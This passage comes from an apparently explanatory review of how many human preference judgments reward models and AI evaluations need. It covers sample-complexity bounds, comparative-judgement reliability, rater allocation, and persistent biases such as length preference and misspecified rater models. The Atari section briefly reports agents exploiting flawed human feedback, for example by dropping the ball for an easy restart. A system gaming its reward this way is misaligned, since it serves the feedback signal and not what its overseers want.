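R⁷ still grows quickly. At a range of 10 it equals 10 million, while e^R is about 22,000 and e^(2R) is about 485 million. The new bound is clearly better for very wide ranges, but whether it is better for moderate ones depends on the exact exponent in the older bounds and on unstated constants in both the old and new bounds.

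The experiments do not settle that either. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using a reward model to simulate the rater. On prompts like those used in training, a simplified version of their algorithm had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods. The differences are small, and the test did not vary the range of rewards.

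A separate experiment better supports the explanation. The researchers trained one policy on comparisons between pairs of its own answers, and another on comparisons between its answers and those of the starting policy. After two rounds, both beat the starting policy about 87% of the time. After three, the policy trained on pairs of its own answers beat it 91.2% of the time and the other 89.4%, as one would expect if a weak opponent makes further progress hard to detect.

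*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, from January 2026, uses a tighter analysis to remove part of the exponential. In its bound on the squared error, one of two limits on the range of rewards appears only inside a logarithm, but the other still appears in an exponential factor.

### Getting only the order right

A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) builds a theory of pair accuracy on this fact. The size of the true gaps (the margin) and the connectivity of the comparisons determine how many comparisons a given accuracy requires.

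Connectivity describes how well comparisons of some pairs of answers determine the score gaps in other pairs. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never a member of one pair with a member of the other, millions of judgments cannot show whether B is better than C, unless the answers share features that link them. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as the lowest value of a ratio across all pairs of reward models that the developers might fit. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two models' score gaps on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on the answers the system will meet in use. Connectivity is near zero when two models can have almost the same score gaps on the compared pairs but different gaps between answers the system will meet in use.

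The resulting guarantee holds for any threshold k:

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D × (complexity) / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If most gaps are large, k can be large, and the subtracted term is small even with a modest dataset. If many pairs are near ties, k has to be small, and dividing by its square makes the subtracted term large. The number of comparisons therefore still follows an inverse-square law for the hardest pairs, but a developer who can accept mistakes on those pairs doesn't have to collect the extra comparisons.

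Pukdee and colleagues tested the role of margins in a simulation with 16 items. They kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, so that no two were very close. A small neural network trained on the evenly spaced scores ordered more pairs correctly than one trained on the original scores. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it was greatest for the pairs that had originally been closest.

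Another of their simulations shows that the inverse-square rule can poorly predict a trained network's error. When they increased the number of comparisons 1,024-fold, from 128 to 131,072, the rule predicted that the error in the scores would fall by a factor of 32. It fell from 0.242 to 0.098, a factor of about 2.5. This somewhat understates the benefit of more data, because the scores were similarities between −1 and 1, which limited the error even of a network that had learned little. But the last fourfold increase in data reduced the error by only 0.004, well within the variation between runs.

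Their guarantee for neural networks is also weaker than the linear one. With n comparisons, the squared error in the gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving the typical error could take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

To test whether connectivity matters in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. They then tested all four on general instruction-following questions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as a simulated rater.

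| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity to the test questions (× 10⁻⁴) | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by 8 percentage points across the four datasets, even though the number of comparisons was the same. The two datasets with low connectivity concentrate on safety and did worst on general questions. UltraFeedback, which has large gaps and fairly high connectivity, did best. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences from other differences, such as label quality. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Still, the number of comparisons is a poor guide to accuracy unless the pairs resemble those the model will have to judge.

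All four models also did far better than their score errors would suggest. With 10,000 comparisons and about 4,000 weights, the large-sample formula gives a typical gap error of at least 1.3, though the formula is not guaranteed to hold with so little data. An error that large makes it impractical to measure small gaps, but it has much less effect on the order of pairs whose gaps average around 10.

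### What a KL penalty changes

If a developer wants a good policy and trains it with a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε can sometimes grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Making the loss ten times smaller then takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred.

The penalty makes the policy respond gradually to the scores. Without it, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest score, so a small error can switch it entirely from one answer to another. The loss can be as large as the error. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small error in the scores then shifts the probabilities slightly. Near the optimum, slight shifts cost very little, and the loss is roughly

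(variance of the score error) / 2τ

Suppose the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time, the true reward gap between them is 1 and τ is 1. The best policy gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. If the reward model estimates the gap at 1.1, the resulting policy gives the better answer 75.0% of the time, and its penalised reward is about 0.001 below the best policy's. With an error of 0.01 in the gap, the shortfall would be about 0.00001. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many comparisons, but it also makes the shortfall a hundred times smaller.

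*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) turns this into a guarantee. The number of comparisons is at most proportional to

max(η²D², η/ε) × log N

η corresponds to 1/τ in the calculation above, so a weaker penalty requires more comparisons. D measures how well the starting policy covers the answers that matter. N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate closely. For a linear model, log N is roughly proportional to the number of weights. For small ε, the paper also proves a lower bound proportional to η log N/ε in a related problem where the system observes rewards directly.

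The guarantee assumes that the range of rewards is a fixed constant, that D is finite, and that developers collect labels in two stages, with new comparisons after a first round of learning. The term η²D² is a minimum number of comparisons that does not depend on ε. If η and D are both 10, for example, this term is 10,000, while η/ε is only 1,000 at an ε of 0.01 and becomes the larger term only when ε falls below 0.001. At moderate precision, the number of comparisons required may therefore depend mainly on coverage.

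The target is also easier to reach, because ε here is the distance from the best penalised policy, which gives up some true reward to stay near its starting point. A developer who wants to come within ε of the best true reward has to weaken the penalty until it reduces true reward by no more than about ε. That makes τ proportional to ε and η proportional to 1/ε, so η/ε is again proportional to 1/ε². Chen and colleagues' guarantee fits this pattern. They measure a policy by its true reward, require the penalty to shrink as the number of training rounds grows, and need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

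## How many judgments make one score reliable?

The inverse-square rule gives the number of judgments needed to measure one gap. Schools and exam boards need a score for every essay, and education researchers have measured how many comparisons that takes. Each essay needs roughly 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

Precision here means the reliability of each item's score. People who test AI systems often care less about any single item than about which of two systems is better overall. For them, the best number of ratings per item can range from one to a hundred, depending on how they compute the result.

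### Two measures of reliability

In comparative judgement, judges look at two pieces of student work at a time and choose the better one. Researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model to these choices to give each piece a score. The method suits art, academic writing and mathematical problem solving because their quality is hard to break down into a list of criteria. Developers collect preferences between AI answers for much the same reason.

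Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe two common measures of reliability. Scale separation reliability (SSR) uses the standard error that the model reports for each score:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

Suppose the scores of a set of essays have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance is 4, and each score has a standard error of 0.9. The average squared error is 0.81, and SSR is (4 − 0.81)/4, or about 0.80. Researchers usually accept an SSR above 0.70.

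Split-halves reliability (SHR) instead checks whether different judges would have produced the same scores:

1. Split the judges at random into two groups.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons separately.
3. Calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.
4. Repeat with new random splits, usually 100 or 1,000 times, and take the median or mean of r.

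Researchers split the judges rather than the essays because dividing the essays would break up many of the pairs and leave some essays without a usable score (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017, *Scale Separation Reliability*).

SHR underestimates the whole study's reliability because each set of scores uses only half of the comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues calculated SSR and SHR for 101 judging sessions, and the medians were 0.91 and 0.79. The usual correction, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the SHR, raises 0.79 to 0.88, which removes most of the difference.

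In some studies the two measures remain far apart. One group of nine novices had an SSR of 0.76 but an SHR of only 0.26, or 0.41 after the correction. SSR treats all disagreement as chance, so it can be too high when judges have different standards. It is also too high when software chooses each new pair based on earlier answers. Kinnear and colleagues found a mean SSR of 0.92 with such adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it, among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item. They based the rest of their analysis on the 64 sessions they knew were non-adaptive.

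### Ten comparisons, or forty-one?

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments, with an average of 84 items and 29 judges each. Assessments needed 10 to 14 comparisons per item to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90.

These figures count each comparison twice, once for each of the two items in it. Scoring 100 essays therefore takes 500 to 700 judgments for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. At a minute per judgment, that is 8 to 12 hours for 0.70 and 22 to 31 hours for 0.90. At the same speed, giving each of 10,000 AI answers its own score with a reliability of 0.90 would take 2,200 to 3,100 hours.

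Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma recommend at least 41 comparisons per item in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022). They simulated sets of 20 to 100 items whose true scores they knew, and added one random comparison at a time until each item had about 200. They then calculated the true reliability, as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores, and compared it with SSR.

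Their recommendation concerns the accuracy of SSR, not of the scores. With 41 comparisons per item, SSR fell no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of cases. Tightening that margin to 0.05 took 72 comparisons, 0.03 took 112, and 0.01 took more than 200. They based the recommendation on the worst case they simulated, which had only 20 items and true scores close together. They say that a study with fewer than 41 comparisons per item may still have good scores, but that SSR can't be used to tell whether it does.

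Kinnear and colleagues, who had the largest collection of real data, concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They probably mean 1,000 comparisons for 100 essays, with each essay appearing in 20, because they suggest counting that way when planning a study. If they mean that each essay should appear in ten comparisons, 500 are enough. Twenty appearances per essay is between the two figures from Verhavert and colleagues, and ten matches the lower one.

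They also advise aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of 0.7. To find out how SSR relates to agreement between groups of judges, they split each session's judges in two, calculated SSR for one half, and correlated its scores with those of the other half. When SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 sessions. The usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient for SSR, since 95% of all 101 sessions passed it on SSR but only 67% on SHR.

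The recommendations differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Scores can be adequate after 10 or 20 comparisons per item and very good after about 30, but a trustworthy estimate of their reliability requires 41.

They also differ because some sets of items are harder to score than others. If an item takes part in m comparisons, and each carries an average Fisher information of w, the squared standard error of its score is about 1/(m × w). Reliability is the true variance V divided by the sum of V and this squared error. Solving for m gives

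m ≈ [reliability / (1 − reliability)] / (V × w)

For normally distributed true scores and random pairs, the formula gives these numbers of comparisons per item:

| Variance of true scores | Reliability 0.70 | Reliability 0.80 | Reliability 0.90 | Reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 39 | 87 | 184 |
| 1.59 | 9 | 16 | 35 | 74 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 23 | 48 |

Crompvoets and colleagues took the middle variance, 1.59, from a real set of 135 student essays about having children. At that variance, the formula gives 9 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 35 for 0.90, close to what Verhavert and colleagues measured. The formula leaves out uncertainty in the opponents' scores, so the number of comparisons actually needed should be slightly higher.

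Items closer in quality, with a variance of 0.5, need about two and a half times as many comparisons. This matters for AI systems because answers sampled from one good model are likely to be closer in quality than a class's essays. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) calls ten judgments per script a "static target", and a fixed number can't suit all these cases.

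### From 0.70 to 0.90

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when researchers collect k times as many judgments of the same items:

new reliability = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the current reliability. The formula holds because averaging k times as many independent judgments divides the noise variance by k and leaves the true variance unchanged. Doubling the number of judgments raises a reliability of 0.70 to 0.82. With k = 2, the formula is also the split-half correction.

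The number of judgments needed is r/(1 − r) at the target reliability divided by r/(1 − r) at the starting reliability, where r is the reliability. Raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.90 takes 9 divided by 2.33, or 3.9, judgments.

| Rise in reliability | Judgments needed, as a multiple of the present number |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 3.9 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 8.1 |
| 0.70 to 0.99 | 42 |

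The measured rise was less steep than the formula predicts. In Verhavert and colleagues' figures, the number of comparisons needed rises from 10 to 14 up to 26 to 37, about 2.6 times as many. From the same starting range, the formula predicts 39 to 54 comparisons for a reliability of 0.90.

The formula could still be right, because the measurements come from different assessments rather than from one that kept growing. The assessments that reached 0.90 may have had essays that differed more in quality or judges who agreed more. In the table of variances above, 23 comparisons bring a set with widely spread scores to 0.90 but a closely bunched set to only 0.70.

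Comparing studies can also understate how much additional comparisons improve reliability. In a line fitted to Kinnear and colleagues' 64 non-adaptive sessions, SSR rises from 0.83 at 10 comparisons per item to only 0.90 at 100, where the Spearman–Brown formula would predict 0.98. But the number of comparisons explained only 28% of the variation in SSR, and researchers may well collect more comparisons when they expect the items to be hard to separate.

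In three food tastings from the same collection, members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza, and SSR stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. By the formula above, the true scores must have had a standard deviation below about 0.4, while measured scores across the collection typically have one of 1.5 to 3.5. People like different foods, so when their choices are pooled, each sample wins about half its comparisons.

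The judges' expertise matters too. Verhavert and colleagues looked for a plateau, where a lot of extra effort raises reliability only slightly. Assessments with expert or peer judges were more likely to reach it than those with novices. Perhaps experts and peers agree with one another more than novices do, so their scores settle before the study ends, while novices' scores are still improving.

*Howzat?* (2024) applied comparative judgement to programming hints for beginners, some written by people and some by AI systems. The hints covered four pieces of code, and the reliabilities for the four sets were 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take 1.3 times as many judgments for the most reliable set and 2.7 times as many for the least reliable. However, at a normal reading speed, the judges can't have read most of the hints in full, so spending longer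 on each comparison might help more than adding judgments.

### More items or more raters per item?

Developers who test an AI system on a fixed budget can pay for more items or for more raters per item. If they want the system's average score, and raters' errors are independent, the squared standard error of that average is

(variance between items) / N + (variance between raters on one item) / (N × K)

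N is the number of items and K the number of ratings for each. The budget fixes N × K, so the second term doesn't depend on how the ratings are divided. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the standard error is smallest with one rating per item. If both variances are 1 and the budget is 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.045 with one rating per item and 0.077 with five.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this choice on machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in the output of 15 systems translating from English into German and 13 translating into Chinese. Three of them rated every translation of every document, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often two studies of the same design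 agreed. They counted two studies as agreeing only if the second ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

At every budget, studies with one rating per translation were more stable than studies with two ratings and half as many documents. The researchers had only three ratings of each translation, so they could not test larger numbers. The raters were experienced professionals, and the researchers warn that the balance of noise may differ for other kinds of rating.

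The assignment of raters mattered even more. In the German data, stability was about twice as high when the same person rated every system's translation of a document as when the researchers assigned translations freely. A harsh rater who scores every system lowers all their scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. Direct comparisons between two answers cancel harshness in the same way.

The advice to use one rating per item works for people who want to know which system is better on average, but not for those who need an accurate score for each item. Riley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an accurate score for a single segment of translation, usually one sentence, takes at least 15 ratings. Rating and comparing are different tasks, but that number is similar to the 10 to 20 comparisons that education researchers recommend.

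Other tests measure how closely a model reproduces human opinion, for example when it rates how toxic a comment is. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that such tests can benefit from as many as 100 responses per item. No public dataset has that many for enough items, so they simulated the responses. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 comments. They drew the responses of simulated raters and of an ideal model from the same distribution, and added errors to make a worse model. They checked whether a statistical test could distinguish the two models.

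The answer depended on how the models were scored. One measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the raters' mean response. With the total number of responses fixed, the test became more sensitive as the number per item rose from a few towards 100. With 1,000 items, finding a significant difference took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 human judgments.

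Suppose responses to an item vary with a standard deviation of 1. One model matches the raters exactly, and another is 0.3 too high on every item. With five responses per item from the raters and from each model, the matching model has an average error of 0.50 and the other has 0.56, because most of the measured error comes from chance. With 100 responses, the errors are 0.11 and 0.30. Adding more items with five responses each would make the averages more stable, but the difference between the models would still be only about 0.06.

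Homan and colleagues also counted the share of items on which one model came closer to the raters than the other. For this measure, it worked better to have more items with fewer responses each. A slight change in an item's scores usually doesn't change which model is closer, so extra responses per item add less.

Part of the benefit of more responses in these simulations came from the models, which also gave K responses to each item. Generating more model responses costs little compared with hiring raters, so a developer could get that part of the benefit without paying for 100 raters. The simulated raters were also independent from item to item, whereas real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each.

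*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* drops that assumption by using real ratings that can be traced to individual raters. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 conversations with an AI system. The researchers simulated some studies by drawing raters separately for each conversation, and others by using a single group throughout, so that a strict rater affected the whole study. They compared a model that matched the raters with a copy that had 30% of its responses scrambled.

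Measured by mean absolute error, both versions could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings. When the group stayed the same, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, which left only ten conversations in the test. With 20% of responses scrambled, the budget needed also rose, from 1,000 ratings to 2,500.

For toxic comments, the researchers kept together the batches of 20 that the same people had rated. When they scored models by mean absolute error, this raised the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20 and doubled the total ratings needed from 500 to 1,000. With accuracy against the most common rating as the metric, one rater per comment was best whether or not the batches were kept together, but keeping them together raised the total ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

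Habits that raters carry from item to item add a third term to the formula for the standard error, roughly the variance between raters divided by the number of raters. Hiring more raters reduces this term, whether they all rate the same items or divide the items among themselves, but giving the same raters more items doesn't.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The researchers tested no more than 100 raters per item, so the best number for the conversations could be higher. The toxicity data has five ratings per comment, so simulated groups of 9 or 20 must include some people more than once. The results also conflict with Homan and colleagues' on one point. When the researchers counted which model came closer on more items, the best number of raters was 100 for the safety conversations but 4 for the toxic comments.

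Developers who collect comparisons to train a reward model need neither an accurate score for each answer nor a ranking of systems, because the model pools information across items. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study in favour of labelling more items once each instead of labelling the same items repeatedly. Following that advice, Wang and colleagues could have covered three times as many pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* with the same number of judgments, by collecting one per pair instead of three. They would then have had no second opinion to help them spot a careless rater or an ambiguous pair.

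## Which errors remain however many judgments are collected?

This section measures precision by the error in the estimated reward gap. Collecting more judgments reduces only the errors that vary at random from one judgment to the next. Errors that raters share stay the same size, and so do errors in how developers interpret raters' choices. Once these fixed errors exceed the random error, further judgments add little precision.

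### Bias and variance

Suppose n people each estimate the gap between two answers, and developers average the estimates. Every estimate is off by a fixed amount b, called the bias, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of s. The average then has

mean squared error = b² + s²/n

The random errors are independent and average to zero, so nothing else enters the formula. If b is 0.1 and s is 1, the typical error (the square root of the formula) falls like this:

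| Judgments | Typical error with no bias | Typical error with a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1000 |

Increasing the number of judgments from 100 to 10,000 cuts the error by 90% without the bias, but by only 29% with it. Halving the bias while staying at 100 judgments lowers the error to 0.112, which achieves almost three quarters of that 29% reduction.

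A comparison gives less information than a direct estimate of this kind. Near a tie, s is 2 under the Bradley–Terry model, so a bias of 0.1 is as large as the random error after 400 comparisons. This bias is easy to miss because it changes an even split only to 52.5% to 47.5%.

A large sample also makes a biased estimate look trustworthy. With 10,000 judgments and a true gap of 1, the estimate will be close to 1.10 with a standard error of 0.01, and the usual 95% interval, from 1.08 to 1.12, excludes the true gap. Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so high reliability doesn't rule out bias either.

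### Length and style

People tend to prefer longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that language-model judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and that people chose it slightly more often. Under Bradley–Terry, a 60% win rate means a gap of 0.41, about four times the bias in the example above.

Some of that preference may be sound, since a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needs. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs constructed to differ in quality, and people preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. The better outputs were usually longer, and length was associated with about 66% of the advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points. The paper cautions that this need not be bias, because length and quality may go together naturally.

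More judgments of the same outputs can't show how much of the effect of length is bias. If all of it were, length would have inflated the gap from 0.23 to 0.70, and the bias would exceed the random error after about 20 comparisons. If none of it were, the gap would need no correction. Leaving out any one annotator kept the 66.9% figure between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single person was responsible for the result, but this check can't detect a bias that all the annotators share. A better test would compare outputs of equal quality and different length.

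*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) comes closer to holding quality constant. Participants read two sets of notes on language that demeans disabled people, one written by an AI system and one by a person. When they scored the notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with both sets about equally. But 43.9% preferred the AI system's notes overall, 23.4% preferred the person's, and the rest had no preference. The researchers attribute the difference to style and structure, and say tone probably contributed too. A confident tone could plausibly sway raters in the same way, especially when they cannot check the facts.

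People seem to choose formatted answers less often than language models do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers in which one version used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five language models tested on the same pairs chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. It would take about 400 judgments to establish a true split of 57 to 43, by the formula for detecting a preference, and the two people made 60.

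Paying raters for accuracy may not remove biases like these. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Participants with more negative attitudes towards AI corrected the suggestions more often, including some that were right. This finding is less certain than the one about bonuses, because more than half of the participants skipped the survey on attitudes. But it suggests that the people a developer recruits can shift the labels in one direction, and hiring more people of the same kind would preserve the shift.

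### Distinctions that raters miss

When raters see no difference between two answers, half will choose one and half the other. The estimated quality gap from a million comparisons will then be 0, give or take 0.002, even if the true gap is 1.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found errors of this kind by comparing human labels with perfect ones. The researchers trained systems on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments a program labeled the comparisons using the true score, but in others contractors watched the clips and chose between them. The researchers assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so the full set took about nine hours of human time.

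In the game Q*bert, a player scores by covering tiles. The reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, while the model trained on the program's labels did. The pattern was similar in the game Hero. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, the difference hardly mattered, and both models' predicted rewards tracked the true score well. A fixed error in the score of a single clip can therefore be harmless to the policy.

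Systems trained on the human labels did clearly worse than those trained on the program's labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, so Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to the program's labels to see how much that mattered. At those rates, the mistakes had little effect in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

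The other cause was that the contractors' feedback rewarded different behavior than the game score did. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game does not do, and the system learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The system sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because the restart offered an easy hit.

Whether these are errors depends on whose preferences count as true. A contractor who dislikes watching the character die has reported that dislike accurately, and only the game's designers would call it a mistake. But presumably no contractor wanted a player that drops the ball on purpose. The evidence is also limited. The researchers ran each human experiment only once per game, and in Pong extra human labels improved the result significantly, so collecting more judgments could remove at least part of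 the shortfall there.

Even the program's error-free labels showed only which of two clips was better, not by how much. In Seaquest, the player earns far more by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies, but the comparisons did not show how much more.

### When raters follow a different rule

A reward model also needs the right assumption about what raters are judging. For tasks with several steps, developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls partial return. People may instead judge how good the decisions were, which depends on where the clip leaves the player. The paper measures this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play.

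One study compared partial return and regret using a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid to a destination. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1, and arriving earns 50. In a made-up example, one clip shows the vehicle making three moves away from the destination and collecting a coin, and the other shows it making three moves towards the destination without collecting one. Partial return compares the points earned within each clip, −2 and −3, so 73% of raters should prefer the clip with the coin. Regret also counts where the vehicle ends up. The first vehicle ends six moves further from the destination than the second, which leaves it 5 points worse off after counting the coin, so fewer than 1% of raters should prefer its clip.

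If raters judge clips by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return, the reward model will attribute that difference of 5 to the moves in the clips. More labels will make this mistaken estimate more precise without correcting it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose instead of changing the assumption. Everyone first learned the game's true rewards so that the researchers could check the choices against those rewards.

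- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people in each group compared clips with the partial return, the regret, or neither on display. Both displays moved choices significantly towards the matching rule. Outside an experiment, nobody has these numbers to show.
- **Training.** Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the two quantities, or received no such training, and then judged 50 pairs each. Both kinds of training worked in the same game. When the researchers moved people to a new game with different rewards, training in partial return still shifted their choices, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that the regret calculation tired people out.
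- **Rewording the question.** Nine people in each group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", "Which path reflects better decision-making?" or a neutral question. The first wording had a small but significant effect in the intended direction. The second did not.

When people followed the assumed rule more closely, their choices usually produced a better reward model. People trained in partial return followed that rule well, but the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the rule. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change whether finishing the journey is worthwhile.

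Training also takes time. The researchers paid $15 an hour, which came to $7.50 for each person in the training experiment and $3.75 for each person in the rewording experiment, who took about half as long. Including instructions, each comparison took roughly 36 seconds with training and 18 without. The researchers also discarded the data of 19 of 49 people in the first experiment and 33 of 60 in the second, mostly because those people did not pass a test of whether they understood the game. Each usable label therefore took considerably more rater time than these averages.

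Most language models today learn from judgments of single answers, where the two rules give the same result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter more as developers train models on longer tasks.

### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Raters can also disagree because they want different things or understand the task differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and slips, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. Developers can reduce the noise by correcting mistakes and rewriting instructions, but the signal would remain even if every rater were perfectly careful.

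*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as underspecified tasks and response style. A request to explain gravity, for instance, leaves open whether the reader is a child or a physics student, so two careful raters could prefer different answers. Bradley–Terry reward models treat all such disagreement as chance.

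Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters had an agreement ratio of 0.779 on which text answered the prompt better and 0.641 on which better matched an author's style. They agreed much less on which text would be more useful to edit. The researchers concluded that preferences about style are more subjective and vary from person to person.

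An agreement rate alone doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose 60% of judgments favour a short answer over a long one. Everyone may slightly prefer the short answer and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Either way, two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.41 between the answers' scores. To tell the two cases apart, developers would have to ask the same people again. A person would repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

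If raters fall into two camps, 10,000 judgments will measure the split to within about one percentage point. But the gap of 0.41 reflects the mix of the two camps, not any one person's preference. The gap also depends on who is recruited, because a pool in which 60% prefer long answers would reverse the ranking.

Votes can even favour the answer with the lower average reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by a gap of 2 and 40% prefer B by a gap of 6. B is better by 1.2 on average, if strength of preference can be compared between people at all. But more people prefer A, so it receives 53% of the votes and the reward model puts it ahead by 0.12. The model's ranking is wrong and its estimate of the gap is off by 1.3, and collecting more labels will not correct either error.

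A developer who has to give everyone the same answer might be content with the majority's choice, in which case the mixture is the right thing to estimate. If the system is meant to suit each user, the error remains however many judgments are collected, unless the model can distinguish between users.

### Are people's preferences that precise?

The calculations so far assume that each person has an exact preference to discover. Experiments in economics cast doubt on that, even for choices much simpler than comparing two essays.

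Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, asked 89 students and staff at an Australian university to compare a fixed lottery with a series of alternatives that became steadily better or worse. People could answer that they "definitely" or "probably" preferred one of the two. One fixed lottery offered a 60% chance of $60. On average, people definitely preferred the alternative when it was better than a 15% chance of $60 and otherwise $20, and definitely preferred the fixed lottery when the alternative was worse than a 90% chance of $20. These two points differ by about $8 in average payout, and between them people only "probably" preferred one or the other.

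Across the lotteries, this uncertain zone covered 21% to 28% of the range in which neither option was obviously better. Butler and Loomes (2007) had used the same idea in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to explain why people sometimes choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other.

Nobody paid the participants to report their uncertainty accurately, so some may have expressed doubt merely because the researchers offered the option. A later experiment at the University of Nottingham gives reason to take the reports seriously. In it, 79 people compared lotteries with lists of guaranteed sums and marked the sums where they were unsure which they preferred. For the average lottery, 87% of people marked at least one sum. The lotteries with wide ranges of uncertainty were also those whose valuations changed most when people saw them again. But the width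 of a person's range explained little of the inconsistent behaviour that Butler and Loomes had hoped to account for.

Averaging still works if uncertainty only makes a person's choices vary, because the Bradley–Terry model describes that kind of variation. It doesn't remove the error when people settle their uncertainty by looking at the other options. Butler and Loomes describe an experiment in which people ranked the same two lotteries among mostly better or mostly worse alternatives. The two lotteries came out as worth about 50% more among the worse ones. Adding a thousand participants would have made the estimates from both settings more precise without showing which was right. Raters who see an answer next to a poor alternative may be influenced in the same way.

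### Would slower judgments be better?

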